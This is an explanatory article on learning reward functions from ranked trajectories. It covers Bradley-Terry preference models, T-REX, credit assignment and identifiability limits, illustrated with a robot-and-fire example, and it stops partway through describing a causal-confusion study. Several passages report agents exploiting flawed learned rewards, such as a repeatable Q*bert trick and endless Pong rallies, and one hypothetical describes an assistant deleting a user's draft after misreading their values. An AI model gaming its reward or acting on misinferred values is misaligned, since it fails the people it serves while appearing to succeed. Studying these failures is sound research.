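# Learning Reward Functions from Ranked Trajectories, and the Role of Human Justifications

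## How a ranking of behaviour becomes a reward function

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns what it should achieve from human judgements instead of from a goal that a programmer wrote. In one common form, a person watches the agent attempt a task several times and ranks the attempts from worst to best. An algorithm looks for a function that scores each situation the agent can be in and gives higher totals to the attempts the person ranked higher. The agent then trains on those scores.

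People who rank behaviour can usually also explain their choices. When a person gives reasons for ranking a robot's runs, the robot still has to infer what the person values, because a stated reason might name the thing the person cares about, a means to it, or only a circumstance that excused the act. The robot needs to distinguish these because it will apply its conclusion to situations the person never ranked.

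Researchers turned to human judgements because goals are hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer can write a simple reward that roughly captures the task, but the robot will often find behaviour that scores well and is not what anyone wanted. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward from demonstrations, so it needs someone who can perform the task. Most people cannot steer a machine with many joints and a body unlike their own, but they can still recognise good behaviour.

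### States, trajectories and returns

A state is the situation the agent is in at one moment, such as the position of a robot's joints or the picture on a video game's screen. At each step the agent takes an action and the environment moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and a shorter piece of a trajectory is a segment.

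A state reward function, written r(s), gives each state s a number that expresses how good the state is in itself. The return of a trajectory τ is the sum of the rewards along it:

R(τ) = r(s₁) + r(s₂) + … + r(sₙ)

Many authors let the reward depend on the action as well as the state, and many multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, so that early rewards count for more. Neither addition is needed to study which states of the world a person values. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the rewards, and the agent searches for the policy with the highest expected return. In the preference setting, the agent has only the person's ranking and must estimate the reward function r from it.

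A feature is a measurable property of a state or trajectory, such as whether a door is broken. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, learning the reward means learning the weights. A neural network instead takes raw input, such as pixels, and learns its own features during training.

Suppose a robot stands outside a closed room with a person inside. In some runs there is a fire, which harms the person unless the robot breaks the door. The ranker values the person being unharmed at +10, a broken door at −2, and a fire at 0. Each feature counts once per trajectory, as if the robot recorded it in a single state.

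| Trajectory | Person unharmed (+10) | Door broken (−2) | Fire (0) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, door broken | yes | yes | yes | 8 |
| Fire, door left alone | no | no | yes | 0 |
| No fire, door left alone | yes | no | no | 10 |
| No fire, door broken | yes | yes | no | 8 |

The robot sees the four runs and the ranking, but not the numbers. When asked why they chose the run in which the robot broke the door during the fire, the person says "there was a fire". Fire is a permitting condition, a circumstance that makes the act acceptable but has zero weight in the person's values.

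### The probability of a preference

People are not perfectly consistent, so the standard method predicts how likely a person is to prefer one trajectory to another. It uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each trajectory gets a strength equal to e raised to its return, and the probability that the person prefers A to B is A's share of the combined strength:

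P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Dividing the top and the bottom by e^R(A) leaves

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), applied to the difference between the two returns. Equal returns give a probability of one half, and each additional unit of difference multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate how often one beats the other.

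In the fire example, breaking the door during the fire has a return of 8 and leaving it alone has a return of 0. σ(8) is about 0.9997, so the person would almost never prefer leaving the door alone. With no fire, leaving the door alone has a return of 10 and breaking it has a return of 8. The difference is only 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so a person with these values would pick the run with the needlessly broken door in roughly one comparison out of eight. The size of a reward therefore implies how often the person would choose each run.

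Real raters make mistakes even when the difference is large, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This would lower the two figures to about 0.95 and 0.84. The formula also relies on the stronger assumption that people judge a trajectory by the sum of its rewards, and researchers have proposed other models of how people judge.

### Fitting the reward and training on it

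The reward model is a function r with adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. Fitting it means choosing the parameters under which the person's actual choices were most probable. In practice one minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, summed over all comparisons:

loss = − Σ log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

This is the cross-entropy loss, which engineers use for most classification problems. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that minimising it is the same as maximising the likelihood. For the comparison between the fire runs, the loss is about 0.0003 if the model gives them their true returns of 8 and 0, 0.69 if it rates them equally, and about 8 if it swaps those returns.

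A ranking of more than two trajectories can be split into pairs. Stanford's course slides, *Learning Rewards*, describe asking people to rank k trajectories, forming all k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and applying the loss to each pair. The four trajectories in the fire example make six pairs, one of which is a tie at 8. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each trajectory and left out pairs that the rater could not compare.

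Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. For one comparison, the step is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability that the model gives to the person's choice. The step is therefore large when the model orders the pair wrongly and almost zero when it confidently orders the pair correctly.

Once the reward model is fitted, ordinary reinforcement learning follows. The agent tries out behaviour, the reward model scores each state, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total score. The two stages usually alternate, because a better policy reaches states that no one has compared yet. Kaufmann and colleagues point out a mismatch between the stages: the reward model is fitted to order trajectories correctly but then used to train a policy, and a model that orders trajectories well can still lead to a poor policy.

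### From comparisons of clips to better-than-demonstrated play

Kaufmann and colleagues trace modern preference learning to two 2011 papers, by Akrour and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues. Most early systems handled small problems or assumed a reward linear in hand-chosen features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to neural networks. Their system ran three processes in parallel: one trained the policy in its environment on the predicted reward, another picked pairs of segments for a human to compare, and the third refitted the reward model to all comparisons collected so far.

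The segments were video clips of one to two seconds, and contractors needed three to five seconds for an average query. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought the agent close to the performance of one that received the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons, the agent learned substantially on most games but never got past the first level of Q\*bert. The method was also tested on a task that had no true reward to compare with. After 900 queries, answered in less than an hour, a one-legged simulated robot performed backflips and landed upright each time.

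In one side experiment, they collected all the comparisons before training began. The model captured only part of the reward, and the agent exploited what the model had missed. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. In another experiment, they varied the length of the clips people compared. The model learned more from each longer clip but less per frame, and with single frames they would have needed significantly more comparisons to reach the same result.

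*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, which looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Inverse reinforcement learning normally looks for a reward under which the demonstrations appear near-optimal, and this ties the agent to the demonstrator's skill. If T-REX's reward captures what improves from the worst demonstration to the best, an agent that maximises it can outperform the best demonstration. A ranking also rules out the trivial solution of zero reward everywhere, which makes any demonstration optimal but cannot place one trajectory above another.

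T-REX fits a state reward r(s) with the loss given above and needs no human input after the initial ranking. For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations of varying quality, produced by a partly trained agent and ranked by true score. They masked the score and the number of lives in the reward model's input. Agents trained on the learned reward beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. They scored 3,336 in Beam Rider, where the best demonstration scored 1,332, and 221 in Breakout, where the best scored 32.

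The failures show that a learned reward can fit a ranking without capturing the goal of the game. In Hero, the agent scored nothing, although the best demonstration had reached 13,235. In Pong, the reward model learned to give high rewards to long games without a clear winner. In Q\*bert, the agent scored 32,346 points against the best demonstration's 800, but the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, and the agent had found a repeatable trick for luring an enemy off the edge of the board that appears in none of the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues describe the method as finding features that correlate with the ranking, but features that correlate with it across a dozen runs may not do so in other runs.

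Those rankings contained no errors. When Brown and colleagues instead asked online workers to compare the demonstrations, the majority judgement matched the true order in 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the best demonstration in five of the eight games. T-REX also learned a usable reward for simulated robots without any human judgements, by treating a learning agent's later attempts as better than its earlier ones.

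### Later uses of ranked trajectories

*TROFI* (2025) applies T-REX to offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Someone ranks some of the trajectories, and a reward function fitted to those can then label the rest with rewards.

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model for many robots and tasks, using more than a million trajectories from 21 robot types. The model estimates how far a task has progressed in each video frame and predicts which of two videos shows the task done better. These predictions come from separate outputs of one network, so training on comparisons improves the shared part of the network that both use. The Bradley-Terry method would instead derive the comparison from the sum of the per-frame estimates. The training program ranked the pairs automatically, placing an expert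 run above a failed one, a run that matched the instruction above one that did not, and a video played forwards above the same video partly rewound. Liang and colleagues report that robots learning from the model had success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those achieved with the best competing reward model. Such comparisons scale well because they need no human rater, but without a rater they carry no information about values beyond finishing the task.

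A study of January 2026 asked how to tell whether a reward function agrees with a person's ranking in the first place. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, work with a score that counts agreements and disagreements over pairs. If the reward function and the person order P pairs the same way and Q pairs oppositely, if X pairs are tied only under the reward function and Y pairs are tied only for the person, the coefficient is

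(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The true weights in the fire example score 1. Suppose a designer took the person's justification to mean that fire is valuable and set its weight to +5. The returns become 13 and 5 for the two runs with a fire, and stay at 10 and 8 for the two without. Four pairs still agree with the person's ranking. One pair is reversed, because the run with a fire and a broken door now outranks the quiet run with the door intact, and the two runs that tied at 8 no longer tie. The coefficient falls to 3/√30, about 0.55.

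Muslimani and colleagues first gave the coefficient to people who write reward functions by hand. Eleven practitioners set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, to match an expert's preferences. Agents trained on the resulting reward functions landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient while tuning, and 20% otherwise. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), and with 11 people it could shrink considerably in a repeat.

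Soft-TAC turns the coefficient into a loss by replacing the count of agreements with a smooth function of the difference in returns. It differs from cross-entropy mainly on pairs that the model gets badly wrong. Cross-entropy keeps adjusting the model at full strength to fit these pairs, even when the label is a mistake, while Soft-TAC adjusts it less as the error grows. With 148 comparisons by one person in Lunar Lander, Soft-TAC reached a landing rate of 0.70 and cross-entropy 0.50, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.29). The task's built-in reward reached 1.00. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Soft-TAC produced clearly faster laps than cross-entropy (271 seconds against 278), but the preference labels came from lap times and the model had only one weight to learn.

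Muslimani and colleagues report a less noticed result that is also less encouraging than the early successes. On Hopper, the one-legged robot that learned backflips, rewards fitted to human ratings gave returns of about 1,000 with either loss, compared with 2,540 for the true reward. They used a fixed set of ratings, whereas Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons as the agent improved, which may explain part of the gap.

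### Spreading one label over many states

A person labels a whole trajectory, but the reward function scores single states. Working out which states account for the label is the credit assignment problem, and the standard loss does little to solve it. Because the return is a plain sum, each comparison raises the reward of every state in the preferred trajectory by the same amount, whether or not that state mattered to the person's choice, and lowers the reward of every state in the rejected one. Differences between states emerge only over many comparisons, as the increases and decreases cancel out for states that appear in both preferred and rejected trajectories.

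The fire example illustrates this with a model that starts with a weight of zero for each feature and takes steps of size 1. In the first comparison, during the fire, the person prefers breaking the door to leaving it alone. The preferred run has two features that the other lacks, the unharmed person and the broken door. The model gave this choice a probability of 0.5, so both weights rise by 0.5. A broken door now adds as much reward as an unharmed person. In the second comparison, without a fire, the person prefers the intact door. The model gave this choice a probability of only 0.38, so the weight of the broken door drops by 0.62, to −0.12, while the weight of the unharmed person stays at 0.5. Two comparisons were enough to separate the features because the second pair differed only in the door.

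Such clean pairs are rare in large problems. *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) observes that many reward functions give the preferred trajectory the higher return. With too few comparisons, the choice among them is arbitrary, and the fitted model can get the returns right but the rewards within each trajectory wrong. It then fails on trajectories that recombine the same states. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) plots the rewards that a standard model assigned along clips of a robot arm closing a box. They were nearly constant, although the true reward varied a great deal. *PRIMT* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models that captured the preferences between whole trajectories but assigned noisy rewards to single steps.

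Gao and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which they say stops pushing the returns of two trajectories apart once the preferred one is ahead. The push actually fades gradually: it is 0.5 when the returns are equal, 0.12 when the preferred trajectory leads by 2, and 0.0003 when it leads by 8. A weaker version of their explanation still holds, because a small bonus on every state of the preferred trajectory is enough to build a comfortable lead, after which there is little pressure to learn which states deserved the bonus.

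Shorter clips make credit assignment easier because fewer states share each label. T-REX cuts pieces out of its ranked trajectories and gives each piece the label of the whole. Some of these labels are false, because a good run can contain a bad stretch. In Atari, Brown and colleagues reduced this mislabelling by never pairing a piece of the better run with a later piece of the worse one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) instead uses full trajectories, despite the harder credit assignment, on the ground that people's judgements of segments do not follow the sum of rewards well.

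Other remedies use outside information about which steps matter. Verma and Metcalf train a second network to predict what happens next, then train the reward model to favour dividing the return according to how much that network relies on each step. On average, this recovered 20% more reward on a set of robot-arm tasks and 15% more on a set of movement tasks. The method assumes that raters attend to the steps that best predict the future, and tests against hand-written rewards cannot show whether people do this. Gao and colleagues give more weight to steps that resemble an expert demonstration. With one demonstration and 100 comparisons, success at closing the box rose from under 2% to 47%. There was no room for improvement on tasks that the standard model had already mastered, such as pulling a lever.

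Both remedies involve guessing why the rater preferred a trajectory, which a comparison doesn't record but the rater could report. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raters choose between two clips and mark the reasons for their choice, and the model learns to predict those reasons along with the reward of each step. The fire example shows why it matters how a designer uses these reasons. In the two comparisons worked through above, the weight of fire stayed at zero, its correct value, because fire was either present on both sides or absent from both and so cancelled out. Yet the reason given for breaking the door mentions the fire, and not the door or the person in the room.

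## What rankings leave undetermined

A reward function is identifiable if the data determine it, given some assumptions about how the data arose. Rankings usually determine it only in part. If two reward functions predict the same result for every comparison, more comparisons of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

This ambiguity is often harmless. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) judge it by its consequences. If every reward function that fits the data leads to the same behaviour, there is no need to know which one is true.

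### Solving for the weights in the fire example

Suppose the robot outside the closed room knows which features matter but not their weights. Write u for the weight of an unharmed person, d for a broken door and f for a fire. The four runs then have these returns:

| Trajectory | Return |
|---|---|
| Fire, door broken | u + d + f |
| Fire, door left alone | f |
| No fire, door left alone | u |
| No fire, door broken | u + d |

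If the person ranking the runs compares only the two with a fire, they prefer the one with the broken door, so u + d + f > f. The fire weight cancels, leaving u + d > 0. The true weights, u = 10 and d = −2, satisfy this, but so do u = 0 and d = 1, which describe an agent that likes broken doors and is indifferent to the person in the room. Repeating the comparison cannot rule out the second pair, because the safety of the person in the room and the state of the door always change together.

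The comparison without a fire adds u > u + d, so d < 0. Together the two results give u > −d > 0, which means that the person's safety has positive value, a broken door has negative value, and safety outweighs the door. The fire weight cancels again, so f = +5 fits as well as f = 0. These comparisons would therefore not contradict a designer who took the remark "there was a fire" as a sign that fire is good.

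To learn about f, the robot needs a comparison between a run with a fire and a run without one. The person prefers the quiet run with the intact door to the fire run with the broken door, so u > u + d + f, or f < −d. This limits f only relative to d. It excludes f = 5 if d is −2, but not if d is −6. The weights u = 20, d = −6 and f = 5 give returns of 19, 5, 20 and 14, in the order of the table, and these match all five strict preferences among the four runs. Only the tie rules these weights out. The person is indifferent between the two runs with a broken door, so u + d + f = u + d, and f must be 0.

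Even the full ranking constrains u and d only by u > −d > 0. The weights (10, −2, 0) and (10, −9, 0), for example, rank the four runs identically but can lead to different choices when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose that during a fire, breaking the door saves the person with probability q. Breaking it then has an expected return of qu + d, against 0 for leaving it alone, so the robot should break the door when q is greater than −d/u. That threshold is 20% under the first weights and 90% under the second, so at q = 50% the robot should break the door only under the first.

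### What a rater's inconsistency reveals

The Bradley-Terry formula can recover the missing sizes from how often the person makes each choice. If they prefer A to B in a share P of repeated comparisons, the difference between the returns is log(P/(1 − P)). Suppose a person picks the intact door in the quiet building 88% of the time and the broken door during the fire 99.97% of the time. Then −d = 2 and u + d = 8, so u = 10. A rater whose mistakes follow this formula therefore reveals more than one who makes none, and Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general.

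In practice the extra information is fragile. At a difference of 8, the person picks the worse run about once in 3,000 comparisons, and at a difference of 7 about once in 1,100. Measuring rates this low would require asking a rater the same question thousands of times, which no one does. The result also depends on the exact form of the noise. If 10% of the person's answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues allowed for, but the designer doesn't account for them, the formula gives u = 4.62 and d = −1.68. The order of the four runs is still right, but the robot breaks the door only when the chance of a rescue reaches 36%, while the person would want it to act at 20%.

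### Which changes to the reward leave the data the same

Skalse and colleagues work out how ambiguous the reward function remains under many kinds of data. They assume a finite number of states and actions, a known discount factor γ, infinitely long trajectories, unlimited data, and a rater who judges trajectories by their return. They let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state.

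One change to the reward, potential shaping, recurs throughout their results. It gives each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s) and replaces the reward by

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives a bonus based on a state's potential, Φ, when it enters the state and loses that bonus when it leaves. Along a trajectory, each bonus cancels against the deduction one step later, and discounting shrinks the last bonus towards zero, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. If all starting states have the same Φ, every return shifts by the same amount and no comparison between trajectories changes. A learned reward could therefore include a bonus for standing at the door, deducted on leaving, even if the person doesn't value standing there.

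| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| How often each segment wins against each other segment, with Bradley-Terry noise of known scale | None, except on transitions that cannot happen |
| The same for complete trajectories from a starting state | Potential shaping with equal Φ at all starts; any change on transitions the agent cannot reach |
| Error-free order of all segments | Multiplication by a positive number; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
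| Error-free order of complete trajectories | At least potential shaping with equal Φ at all starts, multiplication by a positive number, and changes on unreachable transitions |
| Error-free choices between gambles over complete trajectories | Exactly the three changes in the row above |
| The set of all optimal policies | Any change under which the best actions in each state remain the best |

The result in the first row is stronger than a real study can achieve. Its proof compares a single step with an empty segment, whose return is zero, and infers the step's reward from the odds of preferring one to the other. A human rater cannot sensibly compare a moment of video with no video. If all clips have the same length and rewards are undiscounted, adding a constant to every state's reward changes no comparison. The constant can still change the policy if the agent can end the task early,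 since a large positive constant favours continuing and a large negative one favours stopping.

Restricting the reward to a function of the state, r(s), removes some of the ambiguity but usually not all of it. For instance, potential shaping with a constant Φ still adds the same constant to every state's reward.

The last row of the table shows how much ambiguity an agent can tolerate if it only needs an optimal policy. This row allows more changes to the reward than almost any other, so most kinds of data are good enough. Error-free rankings are an exception because they reveal only order, which does not determine choices between uncertain outcomes, as the thresholds of 20% and 90% showed. Skalse and colleagues add that reinforcement learning often fails to reach the best policy, so a designer may want a reward that also ranks imperfect policies correctly.

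These guarantees hold for one fixed environment, but people often infer preferences to predict or guide behaviour in a different one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how economists estimated Danish car buyers' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then used them to predict the effect of lower taxes. Economists face the same identification problem as engineers, since many reward functions can explain the same choices.

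A change of environment can expose differences between reward functions that previously produced the same behaviour. Suppose ramming a door opens it half the time and jams it otherwise. One reward function gives +1 for either outcome, and another gives +5 for an open door and −3 for a jammed one. Both make ramming worth 1 on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward behaves identically under either, and its demonstrations don't reveal which one it has. If a weaker lock raises the chance of success to 90%, ramming is worth 1 under the first function and 4.2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from such demonstrations can take any expected value wherever an action's outcome probabilities differ in the new environment.

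Rankings of trajectories do better here, because the rater sees some runs in which the door opened and others in which it jammed. They still don't determine the reward for anything that never occurred in the training environment. A robot that trained only in buildings without fires could learn any value of f. Data from several environments narrow the possibilities, just as the comparison in the quiet building ruled out the agent whose reward favored broken doors.

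### Separating what people want from how they choose

So far, the rater has been someone who usually picks the run they value more. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without such an assumption. Their argument concerns behaviour in general and runs as follows:

1. A person's behaviour has two sources: a reward function R, which expresses what they want, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π. The planner contains all their skill, biases and mistakes.
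2. Observation reveals at most the policy. To make the task as easy as possible, suppose the observer already knows what the person would do in every state.
3. For any reward function whatever, some planner produces π, because a planner can ignore the reward and output π regardless. Behaviour alone therefore excludes no reward function.
4. The observer might prefer the simplest explanation, the pair of p and R with the shortest computer program. Any pair that produces π contains a program for π, since one only has to run p on R. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the simplest pair.
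5. Short additions to π yield absurd pairs. One combines a planner that follows π by rote with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever action π takes. These pairs are close to the simplest possible.
6. Reversing the sign of the reward, and making the planner seek low reward instead of high, leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds little to the program. The true pair therefore has a twin of similar complexity with exactly the opposite values.
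7. The true pair also specifies which of the person's choices are mistakes and how serious they are. The policy does not contain this information, so the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones.

They conclude that a preference for simplicity favours the absurd pairs over the true one and cannot distinguish the true one from its opposite. Any policy an agent adopts to serve the person is at least half as bad as the worst possible policy under some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour.

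The same action can fit two opposite reward functions. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player, Alice, holds a full house and calls. She loses only if her opponent Bob has the last two tens, and Bob is playing confidently. Her call makes sense if she wants money and expects to win because of her cards, but it also makes sense if she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and expects to lose because of his confidence.

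The argument applies to rankings too, because answering a comparison is behaviour. If the Bradley-Terry formula includes a factor β, the probability of choosing A is σ(β(R(A) − R(B))). Setting β = 1 with weights of (10, −2, 0) then gives the same probabilities as setting β = −1 with weights of (−10, 2, 0). The second version describes someone who wants the person in the room to come to harm and reliably picks the run they like less. The standard method excludes this rater only because the designer fixes β as positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, meaning a belief about which rewards are likely, or what counts as roughly rational, that cannot be learned from observation alone.

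The claim that behaviour excludes no reward function has a one-line proof. The claims about the absurd pairs and the opposite twin also have proofs, which assume that the programming language can concisely express operations such as changing a sign. But the claim that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that an account of human bias needs many exact numbers, such as how much more an irrelevant figure sways what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even with the order of questions, and that no one has found a simple formula for human rationality.

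These points show only that the true pair is complex. It could still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, if people really do act by pursuing goals imperfectly. The rote planner would then be slightly longer, because it would have to contain the same program. A similar construction could replace the laws of physics with a list of everything that happens, but few would conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

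The opposite twin is harder to rule out. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, so even a small difference in length could make one twin much more probable than the other. But the shorter program may not have the right sign. More observation cannot correct a wrong choice, because both twins predict the same behaviour.

### Testing whether modest assumptions are enough

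People often agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions. They hope that a small set of these would let an observer learn the rest from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this idea on simulated agents that moved through mazes with seven rewarding or punishing squares. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Noisy versions of each sometimes chose worse moves.

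From 8,000 demonstrations, a neural network tried to learn the planner and the rewards together. The researchers then measured how much true reward an optimal agent would earn by following the inferred rewards. These are the averages over all the simulated agents:

| What the learner assumed | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the quality of the planning | 2.6% |
| The demonstrator plans perfectly | 67.0% |
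| The demonstrator makes Boltzmann-distributed mistakes | 79.7% |
| The demonstrator is close to optimal, with details learned from data | 86.4% |
| The true rewards are known in 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes | 89.5% |

The near-optimal assumption was only a starting point. The network first learned to imitate perfect planners, then adjusted to the demonstrations. Learning the biases this way beat both fixed models on average, but without the first step it failed almost completely, as the argument about planners and rewards would suggest. The reply therefore holds in these mazes, but the agents there were built to satisfy the assumption. They all pursued their rewards competently enough, and each kept the same bias in every maze. Shah and colleagues warn that real people may have different biases in different tasks, and they did not test the method on human data.

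A wrong assumption about a person's bias can be worse than a vague one. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but works through the night and misses the deadline. The student misjudged how long the work would take. An observer who blames a weakness for immediate rewards may conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and an assistant acting on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) makes the related point that the range of rewards compatible with someone's behaviour depends on the model of how that person chooses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives exact conditions on how far a demonstrator can depart from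 the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong.

A bias can even help an observer infer what an agent values, if the observer understands the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent walks away from a hole regardless of which of two nearby prizes is larger, so its path doesn't reveal anything about the prizes. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which one that is.

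For rankings, the corresponding assumption is that people usually recognise the better of two runs. This is less demanding than assuming they act near-optimally, but it still excludes a rater who always picks the run they like less. Raters can still make consistent errors. If they always overlook a certain kind of damage, the reward model will not learn to penalise it.

Asking people what they want does not by itself settle what rankings leave undetermined, because statements are behaviour too, and interpreting them takes a model of how people come to make them. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an online essay, discusses how an AI system could learn human values well enough to do better for people than they do for themselves. In the comments, a reader suggests relying on what people say about how they want their lives to go. The essay's author replies that this would assume people are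 not mistaken when they talk about this, which could be wrong.

### How a good fit can produce a poor policy

A reward model can have a very low error on its training data and still make the agent behave badly. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 comparisons are between the two runs with a fire and 10 are between the two without. A model with u = 7 and d = 1 orders 99% of the pairs correctly, but a robot that maximises this reward breaks the door in every building without a fire.

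Training averages the reward model's error over the runs in the data, but the agent is optimized to find the run with the highest predicted return, so it favors runs that the model overestimates. Suppose the data contain 10,000 different runs, each equally often, and the best has a true return of 10. The model predicts the correct return for 9,999 of them but predicts 20 for a run whose true return is 0. Its average error is only 0.002, yet the agent chooses the overestimated run and gets a true return of 0 instead of 10.

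A short calculation shows how low the error must be. Let ε be the average error in the estimated returns, and let m be the smallest share of the training data that any available run has. The agent can prefer a worse run to the best one only if the model underrates the best run, overrates the chosen one, or both. These two errors must add up to at least the loss in true return. Each counts towards the average with a weight of at least m, so

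loss ≤ ε / m

In the example, the limit is 0.002 × 10,000 = 20. The average error would have to be below 0.0001 to guarantee a loss below 1. If the agent can choose a run that never occurs in the data, m is zero and even a perfect fit does not limit the loss.

In the mazes, a model could predict the demonstrator's moves well and still infer rewards that were of little use to an agent. Shah and colleagues also tested how well each learned pair of planner and reward predicted the demonstrator's moves after they rearranged the walls. For the perfect demonstrator, the network without the near-optimal start predicted 72.4% of the moves, but an agent that followed its inferred rewards earned 2.6% of the maximum. With the near-optimal start, the network predicted 63.6% of the moves, and the agent earned 88.5%. When an exact planning algorithm replaced the network, it predicted 25.7% of the moves,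 and the agent earned 98.1%. Several moves are often equally good, so a model can mispredict many of the demonstrator's moves and still locate the reward.

Collecting new comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, lets raters give a low rank to trajectories that the agent finds and the learned reward overrates. But it does not help separate two features that occur together in every trajectory the agent tries.

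## Valued features and features that merely accompany them

A valued feature is one a person cares about for its own sake. An accompanying feature occurs with a valued one in the training data, but the person doesn't care about it. In the training levels of the platform game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always on the right. An agent can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin, because both goals earn the same reward in those levels. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites this case and uses the term reward confusion for similar errors in a reward model.

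### Changing one feature and holding the others fixed

A causal test can separate the two kinds of feature. Take a trajectory, make a copy that differs in one feature only, and ask the person to rank the two. If they prefer one, they value the feature, positively or negatively. If they are indifferent, it merely accompanies something else. The test gives these results for the robot outside the closed room:

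| Feature changed | What stays fixed | Returns with and without the feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Door broken, person unharmed | 8 and 8 | Not valued |
| Door broken | No fire, person unharmed | 8 and 10 | Valued negatively |
| Person unharmed | Fire, door left alone | 10 and 0 | Valued positively |

The last row needs a run that the robot never recorded, in which there is a fire, the door stays intact and the person escapes some other way. Someone would have to stage or simulate this counterfactual, a version of events in which one thing is different.

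The person should compare a run with a copy of that run in which the feature has been changed. When two different runs are compared, changing the feature in one of them can leave the ranking the same, even if the person cares about the feature. During the fire, the run with the broken door has a return of 8, and the run with the intact door has a return of 0. If the robot could have made the rescue without damaging the door, the returns would be 10 and 0, and the ranking would be the same.

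An accompanying feature can mislead the learner even when every label is correct. If it always occurs with the valued feature, more data from the same source do not help. Noisy labels, which misreport the person's preference, are a different problem. If a rater errs at random in 10% of comparisons, repeating each comparison will show which run they usually prefer.

A means brings about something the person values. Breaking the door during the fire, for example, raises the return from 0 to 8 because it leads to a rescue. If the safety of the person in the fire stays fixed, breaking the door lowers the return by 2, so the test has to hold fixed whatever the feature causes. An accompanying feature need not cause anything of value. It may be an effect of the valued feature, as a score display is, or the two may coincide because of how someone designed the training levels.

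If the reward is a weighted sum of features, one pair of trajectories is enough to test each feature, since the difference in return equals that feature's weight. But if features interact, the designer has to repeat the test in different circumstances.

### Accurate reward models that produce failing robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied how accompanying features affect reward models fitted to comparisons. Their main experiments used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

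Each task had a known reward function, which served as the true reward. To produce runs of varying quality, the researchers replaced between 0% and 100% of an expert agent's actions with random ones. They compared every pair among 324 such runs, which gave 52,326 comparisons, and labelled each pair by the true reward. No human rated the runs, and the labels in the main experiment contained no errors. The researchers then fitted a neural network with the Bradley-Terry method and trained one agent on the learned reward and a control agent on the true reward.

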